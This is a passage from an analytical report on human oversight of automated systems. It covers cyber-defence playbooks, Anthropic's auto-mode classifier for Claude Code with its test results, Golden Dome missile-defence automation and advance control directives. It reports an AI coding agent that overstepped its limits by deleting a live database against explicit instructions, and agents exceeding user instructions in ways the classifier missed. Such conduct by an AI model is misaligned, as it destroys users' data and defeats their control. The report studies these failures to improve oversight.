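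Defenders often lose far more time before anyone starts to decide than they do while deciding. Kutscher reports that intruders had a median of 14 days inside a network before detection, up from 11 a year earlier, and a faster playbook can't help until something triggers it. The response may still be slow after detection. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026, it took 19 minutes to detect them, another 19 hours to begin the response and nine more to contain the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). A playbook might have saved most of those 28 hours, but so might a person on call with the authority to isolate machines, even if they had taken half an hour to decide. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes a similar failure in its outline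 of how an AI-run attack could unfold, in which alerts arrive over a weekend marked with the wrong severity and nobody on call gets a message.

Attackers also exploit newly published software flaws faster than most organisations repair them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attempts to exploit one flaw in October 2026 began 19 minutes after it was published. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Moody's study in which organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CyberScoop quotes a Verizon figure of 43 days, but repairs at either pace are far too slow for the worst cases.

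Google found that attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 up to August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The American cyber security agency CISA has accordingly set a short deadline for only the most urgent flaws. Civilian federal agencies have three days to fix the affected equipment, disable it or take it off the internet, as iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* reports. CyberScoop reports that the three-day deadline applied to 1% of flaws at one large agency, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

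Disabling equipment is quicker than fixing it, but somebody must be willing to switch off a service that people are using. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* recommends approving such temporary restrictions in advance. Its main example is an attacker who began building exploits for print-management software and broke into a first victim less than four hours later. The campaign reached 395 organisations, though the attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of those identified. Four hours may be enough to disconnect a print server, but not if a committee must first meet to decide who has the authority to do it.

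An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review is "the step that ensures we lose" in some cyber operations. It adds that reviewers contribute little unless they repeat the machine's work, in which case the machine saves little. But some useful checks take much less effort than the work itself. At QNET, an analyst could have telephoned the employee to ask about the file, which would have taken a few minutes and provided evidence that had not come through Defender. Isolating the computer first keeps the attacker from using those minutes, so in this case an automatic action can give the analyst more of a real choice.

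### When containment shuts out the wrong people

At 99% precision, a company whose software isolates 300 computers a year would wrongly cut off about three employees. It is hard to establish how much harm these mistakes do, because companies have little reason to publicise them and Microsoft's example is a success.

Figures on disabled accounts are equally hard to interpret. Microsoft reports that security teams usually restored accounts its software had disabled, but that in one example 44% were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft suggests that nobody needed these accounts any more, in which case disabling them improved security. But some owners may have been on leave, or waiting for an overworked team to review the incident. Although disabling an account is reversible, an owner who needs it is locked out until someone restores it. A count of complaints or later requests for access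 would help distinguish these explanations.

An attacker might also cause a lock-out deliberately. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS research paper, describes how someone could trigger automatic containment so that an organisation's own defences disable its access. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that in certain conditions this could affect every user account. The SANS paper identifies a possible attack but is not evidence that criminals have used it.

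A 99% precision rate offers little reassurance against an attacker who wants to set off the alarm. Attackers normally try not to, and the rate presumably reflects that, so it could be much lower in this case. Enriquez calls for governance controls, safeguards that take account of users' privileges, and limits on the system as a whole.

One such limit would be a cap on how many accounts the software can disable in an hour. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees sets the cap at ten and requires a person to approve any more. An attacker who triggers the playbook can then lock out ten people before someone has to review what is happening. But if a real intruder takes over 200 accounts in an hour, 190 of them must wait for approval. The company would need someone on duty who could approve them as a group, and it should protect the accounts that staff need to undo the containment.

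### Allow-lists, prompts and classifiers

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also act on permissions that people grant beforehand. Here the user wants the agent to act, and the main worry is that it will go further than the user intended. Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It illustrates three ways to limit what an agent does.

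An *allow-list* gives the agent standing permission to take certain actions, such as reading files. A *per-action prompt* requires the user to approve each command. The third method uses a *classifier*, a second AI model that approves or blocks each action. Anthropic calls this "auto mode" and made it the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code combines fixed rules, a classifier and decisions by the user. The rules allow actions that cannot change anything and edits within the user's project. The classifier checks everything else, including most commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it has flagged. Its input includes the user's requests and the agent's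 actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of the actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Airline pilots made a similar mistake in the consent experiments when they approved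 a change without realising how much else it would alter.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who received per-action prompts approved 97% of them. The company's earlier article reported 93%. The high rate could mean that the agent almost always proposes sensible actions, or that users click without reading.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users review commands carefully or approve them unread. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who read none of them would approve 100%. In that case, users who approve 97% are rejecting more than they need to, but they could still be rejecting the wrong ones. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which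 suggests they can be critical. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different feature, so this does not show how well they spot danger.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and check whether the user or the classifier stops it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. They stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

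The classifier and the testers stopped 137 of the same commands. The classifier alone stopped another 800, the testers alone stopped six, and 110 got past both. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to only 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. This illustrates Ghanem's argument that independence between two checks should be measured rather than assumed.

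Testers also became less attentive over a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although they were under less time pressure than a missile crew.

People would probably do better at work than the testers did in the experiment. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and people in the experiments on automated advice checked more carefully when more was at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between them. The paper's evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the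 sessions, and users who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

### Rules that tired users write

Prompts can also lead users to give up the choice altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

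These users replaced consent with a standing rule, often presumably to dismiss a prompt mid-task. Unlike most people who write rules, someone who clicks "don't ask again" is as rushed as an operator. The rule then also applies to later tasks that the user did not have in mind. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, so the commands still go to the classifier.

A classifier could make human attention more useful by reserving it for doubtful cases. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and apply the rates from Anthropic's tests to 10,000 actions. The classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and eight of the ten dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would examine 48 instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous. Two dangerous actions would still get through unreviewed. Anthropic therefore recommends that people themselves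 review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. This is likely to work only if such reviews are rare, given how quickly the attention of Anthropic's testers declined.

Limiting what an agent can damage is the best protection against actions that nobody catches. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a stored copy. Afterwards, the vendor introduced three safeguards that don't rely on a tired user reading a prompt correctly: automatic separation of test data from live data, easier restoration of earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

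## Golden Dome and the proposal for advance control directives

During a crisis, the operators of Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, might have to switch from approving shots themselves to letting the system choose them. A programmer makes a similar decision about whether an AI agent should ask before each command, but has time to think it over.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has proposed a way for commanders to authorise systems that act too fast for people to follow. Commanders would rehearse the situation in slow motion, then sign a document that states what the machine may do. She modelled this document on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

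### Interceptors in orbit

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome shield in January 2025 to protect the United States against missiles of every kind. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fully meeting the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The first stage, due by 2028, is meant only to deter a limited attack by a rogue state, or a "decapitation" strike that kills the country's leaders before they can respond.

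The newest part of the plan is a layer of interceptors in low orbit, which should begin test flights in 2027. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, explain why these interceptors have so little time to act. Each can be used only once, and can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engines are burning and only if its orbit has brought it within range. In a large attack, hundreds of missiles could be rising together, each within reach of several interceptors, and the system would have to assign interceptors to missiles while ignoring decoys and debris.

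Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds. Satellites need 40 seconds to detect the launch and plot the missile's course, and an interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it. That leaves 30 seconds to brief an operator and get a decision. An operator already waiting for the alarm could perhaps approve one shot in that time, but with 100 missiles there would be only 0.3 seconds for each. Twenty operators sharing the work would have six seconds per missile, but they would have to coordinate, because otherwise two of them might pick the same missile and leave another untargeted.

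So nobody could decide on each shot, but one person might still have time to authorise a response to the whole attack and leave the matching to the computer. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, would rule out even that. She believes the command system must make its decisions without human input, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025).

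Other parts of the shield have more time. A long-range missile coasts for most of its half-hour flight, which gives ground-based interceptors several minutes. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could largely consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska, along with Patriot and similar batteries. New satellites could also help. Retired general Sean Gainey argues in MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says* that earlier warning from space would give people longer to respond. The case for taking people out of the decision is therefore much stronger for the orbiting layer than for the shield as a whole.

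### Automation that increases with the threat

According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, Guetlein said on 14 September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". In this report's terms, the system would begin with consent and move towards a veto or a standing rule.

A good argument for this is that a human check is more useful in peacetime than in war. If letting a warhead through is 100 times as bad as shooting down a harmless rocket, the system should fire when the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. In peacetime, perhaps one suspicious launch in 1,000 is an attack, so somebody should look for more evidence before firing. In a war, nine in ten may be attacks, and a human check would mostly delay the response.

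Gopalaswamy and Dant reply that Guetlein has described "a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system then takes or refuses. They also ask what happens when an object looks like both a launch and a cloud of debris, or when an adversary has learned what moves the slider.

If a person changes the setting, a surprise attack is the hardest case. The orbiting interceptors in the example have three minutes from launch, and the system would still be at its peacetime setting. A decapitation strike, which the first stage is meant to deter, is by definition a surprise attack, and it might kill the people with the authority to change the setting. An officer who raises the setting days earlier, on intelligence that an attack is coming, has plenty of time to think but much weaker evidence. The air traffic controllers Dekker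 and Woods describe had the same trouble deciding when to step in.

Software could move the slider instead, for instance when it detects ten launches at once. The government would then have approved a standing rule for attacks of ten missiles or more. People would approve each engagement only until the software classified the situation as no longer peacetime.

The evidence for the change should also come from a source other than the sensors that supply the targets. A shield that raised its own level on NORAD's false warning of November 1979 would have switched to automatic, with a screen full of false targets, before officers had checked the satellites and radars. But requiring more evidence can also delay or prevent a needed interception. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that in January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning.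 Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

### Provoking the change

An adversary who knew the conditions could try to trigger them at little risk to itself, for example by launching several test missiles together, jamming a satellite or scattering debris. Once switched to automatic, the shield might fire at decoys and open a gap in the orbiting layer, since each interceptor works only once and few are overhead at any moment. It might also destroy another country's civilian rocket, and the United States would have to explain why.

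The adversary could also keep things calm before attacking, so that the shield still needs a person's approval when the attack arrives. The rule author cannot guard fully against both tactics, because making the conditions stricter, and so harder to trigger on purpose, also makes it easier for an adversary to avoid meeting them. Keeping the conditions secret would make both tactics harder, though an adversary could learn something about them by watching how the system responds to tests and exercises.

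Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and they point to Israel's automatic warnings, which the military has practised against thousands of real launches. Golden Dome will have no such record. They also complain that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but its contracts so far include no rule for connecting the two and no test of such a rule.

Officials have since said more about the programme than about this question. In October the task force preparing the shield for use had not yet settled the roles of its three main operations centres, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. It had written a concept of operations in February, so there may be an unpublished answer. In November the programme's deputy director discussed funding in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director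 argues* (2026).

The military wants more speed. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD has called for an automated network that can respond in milliseconds. The Pentagon has also asked companies for software that turns sensor data into threat alerts within five seconds, and preferably two, according to Military Times. The alerts would go to human analysts, supervised systems and fully automatic systems. A faster alert leaves a person more time to decide, but the Pentagon admits in its request that existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart, and a mistake at that stage would affect the analysts and both kinds of system.

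### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons date from 2012. The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, unless the department has replaced it under an order described below. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

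As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, this calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone could make those decisions beforehand, so a person need not approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and only sets requirements. One requirement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), is that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

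The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises, if they engage objects rather than people and protect a crewed base or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack has more missiles than a crew could handle one by one. Patriot batteries and Aegis warships have automatic modes for this situation.

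Golden Dome's orbiting layer would fit the exemption badly. The exemption is meant for local defence, such as protecting a base, which hardly describes an interceptor that hits a missile over the country that launched it. It also covers only systems whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. If the whole engagement takes seconds, even an operator who is present may be unable to stop it in time. The orbiting layer would therefore probably need the senior review, which seems right for a weapon that could shoot down another country's rocket in peacetime. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for urgent military need.

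A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely confuse "operator-supervised" systems with other kinds. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the weapon that hits them. Officials would then have to approve Golden Dome's slider and the rules behind it.

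### Rehearsing a fast attack slowly

The directive leaves open how a commander can exercise judgement over an engagement that is too fast for anyone to follow. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) observes that training can speed up a person's reflexes but not their careful reasoning. If commanders cannot reason carefully during the event, they have to do it beforehand, and they need some way to experience the event at a speed people can follow.

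Simulation could provide this. A planning team of commanders, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and decision-making specialists would slow down a fast engagement and work through each decision in it, including how likely each outcome is. For a slow system, such as an undersea vehicle that drifts for months with little to report, they would speed up the simulation to keep the team's attention. For a swarm, they would run many fast trials and study the range of results. The team can also deliberately corrupt the data. Devitt describes a wargame tool that delays messages and makes sensors inaccurate, so that commanders see what the system does when its information is late or wrong.

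The result is an *advance control directive*, which the commander signs before the system deploys. It describes the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather the system can work in, and the missions it may carry out. It states the commander's goals and how much risk the commander accepts. It also sets out the legal obligations, divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and specifies which records the system must keep. The team must also decide what the system will not do, because the commander is responsible for inaction too. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel encounters a stranded boat and must either help or carry on.

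During the mission, the system compares what it detects with the situations in the directive and acts within the limits the directive sets. When communications resume, it reports what it did, and the team uses the record to revise the next directive.

The directive would be valid only if the commander signing it is free to refuse, knows the relevant facts and has the necessary skills, which Devitt would test. A commander whose superiors withheld information to get a signature would not be morally responsible for the result. Senior officers would need at least a summary of every directive signed under their command and would accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt claims that any justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but she does not argue that autonomous weapons are justified.

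This could have helped in some of the earlier cases. An officer approving names from Lavender's list could have looked up the required score in a signed document. A commander who had rehearsed Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles in slow motion, using friendly jets returning to base, might have seen the danger to the Tornado.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Advance care directives appeared in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. They have authority because patients are deciding about their own bodies. A commander who signs a control directive is deciding about other people who have not consented, such as an enemy crew, civilians near the target, or astronauts on a rocket that resembles a missile.

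Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders take no risk when they sign. She answers that they face legal responsibility and the lasting distress known as moral injury. That may make them more careful, but it is not consent from the people the weapon could kill. The comparison can therefore show how to prepare a decision well, with good information and repeated conversations, but not that anyone has the right to make it. That right would have to come from the laws of war and the state's duty to defend people.

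A hospital's standing order, which lets a nurse give a drug in an emergency without calling a doctor, might be a closer medical comparison. The doctor who signs it is also deciding for other people. The hospital usually limits the order to particular drugs and symptoms and reviews it regularly.

Medical directives also tend to limit treatment. If one does not cover the situation, doctors normally continue treatment and can still reconsider. A control directive permits force, so a mistake in applying it may be irreversible.

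The second weakness is that both signers have to make decisions about situations they have not yet experienced. Healthy people may think they could never bear life on a ventilator and then find that they want it. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because conditions near death change quickly and planning conversations rarely go deep enough. She warns militaries to take this seriously.

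She thinks machines may be easier to plan for than patients, who can change their minds, since engineers can limit what machines do. Unlike patients preparing for death, commanders can also rehearse an attack hundreds of times. But patients usually have a doctor or relative at the bedside who can interpret what they meant, and an enemy, unlike a disease, will study the directive to find a way round it.

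### Asaro's demand

Devitt begins with a requirement from the philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons. Whoever verifies a target and initiates lethal force against it must "be allowed sufficient time to be deliberative", must be suitably trained and informed, and must be accountable. On this view, someone has to deliberate over each use of lethal force.

A control directive could meet much of Asaro's requirement. The commander who signs it has time, training and expert advice, and the signature shows who is accountable. But Asaro requires deliberation about the particular target, and the commander deliberates only about a kind of target. After a month of rehearsal, a commander may know better than anyone when it is right to shoot at a rising missile, but cannot know in advance whether an object later detected over the Pacific will be one. The machine verifies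 that without human deliberation.

Destroying a missile usually kills nobody, so defenders of missile defence can answer that Asaro's demand does not apply. This answer holds when the system correctly identifies a missile, but not when it mistakes an aircraft or a crewed rocket for one. The system then uses lethal force that no person chose, in the cases where a person's deliberation would have mattered most.

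Asaro's demand also rules out much of what people do now. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and little information, which is hardly enough to deliberate. A well-rehearsed directive may produce fewer deaths than that crew would, but it moves further from what Asaro asks. Where time allows, the directive can set the limits while a person still approves each engagement within them. For interceptors with 30 seconds and 100 targets, a government would have to accept that nobody deliberates about each target, or do without the weapon.

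### Events that nobody rehearsed

A planning team can rehearse only a small part of what might happen. If a 60-second engagement runs at one-thirtieth of its real speed, one rehearsal takes half an hour. A team working six hours a day could finish 500 in about 42 days. But 20 conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a failed sensor or a neutral aircraft nearby, make more than a million combinations. Even if all 500 rehearsals went well and were a random sample, the system could still go wrong in about 0.6% of similar situations. The team would also learn nothing about conditions it had left out of the simulator.

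The machine can detect some unforeseen situations, such as the loss of a sensor or a type of object missing from its directive, and can then stop and request human help. The greater danger is a situation that only looks familiar. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when an adversary has set out cardboard cut-outs to fool it. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck, so it would not trigger a stop. An instruction to hold fire in unforeseen circumstances would not help, because the machine would not detect that the circumstances were unforeseen.

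In missile defence, holding fire can also be disastrous. If an orbiting interceptor does not fire at a doubtful target, the layers below can still try to intercept it, and people there have minutes to assess it. No further layer remains after the last battery before the city. A directive could therefore require near-certainty before the first layer fires and allow the last to fire on weaker evidence.

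### Expiry dates, limits of place and a duty of review

An expiry date would keep a directive from remaining in force after the facts behind it have changed. The directive should also lapse when the signer leaves the post, since a successor would otherwise inherit it without having rehearsed it. A raised level of automation needs a much shorter limit. The shield could return to human approval after, say, six hours unless an authorised officer renews the setting. If an adversary had provoked the increase in automation, this limit would partly undo the effect. But the setting could not safely lapse during an attack, and a rule that kept it in force while missiles appeared to be incoming would also keep it in force when the tracks were false. Renewal can also become a habit, as approving commands did for users of AI agents, so officers should have to give current evidence each time.

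A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so limiting where an orbital weapon can fire from would mean little, and any geographic limit has to apply to the target. Commanders could allow automatic fire only at launches from known missile fields, and exclude a civilian spaceport on the day of an announced flight. This would give up some protection, because a submarine can launch from almost anywhere, and a person would have to approve firing at its missiles or the next layer would have to intercept them. The Department of Defense already requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that their commanders intend, and otherwise to stop or request operator input.

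People other than the signer should have the duty to review the directive and the power to suspend it. They would review it after every software update, engagement and change in the adversary's weapons. This would satisfy Baum and Laux's condition for the anticipatory role.

If the shield never fired, reviewers would have little evidence of how its automatic mode behaves, but they could test it on the few hundred rockets that countries launch into orbit each year. The automatic mode could watch every launch with its interceptors locked, and reviewers could count how many rockets it would have attacked. If it made no mistakes in 300 launches, its error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean attacking around three harmless rockets a year. Most of these launches would be single rockets on announced dates, so a record without errors would be much better evidence of how the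 system performs in peacetime than of how it would perform against hundreds of missiles among decoys.
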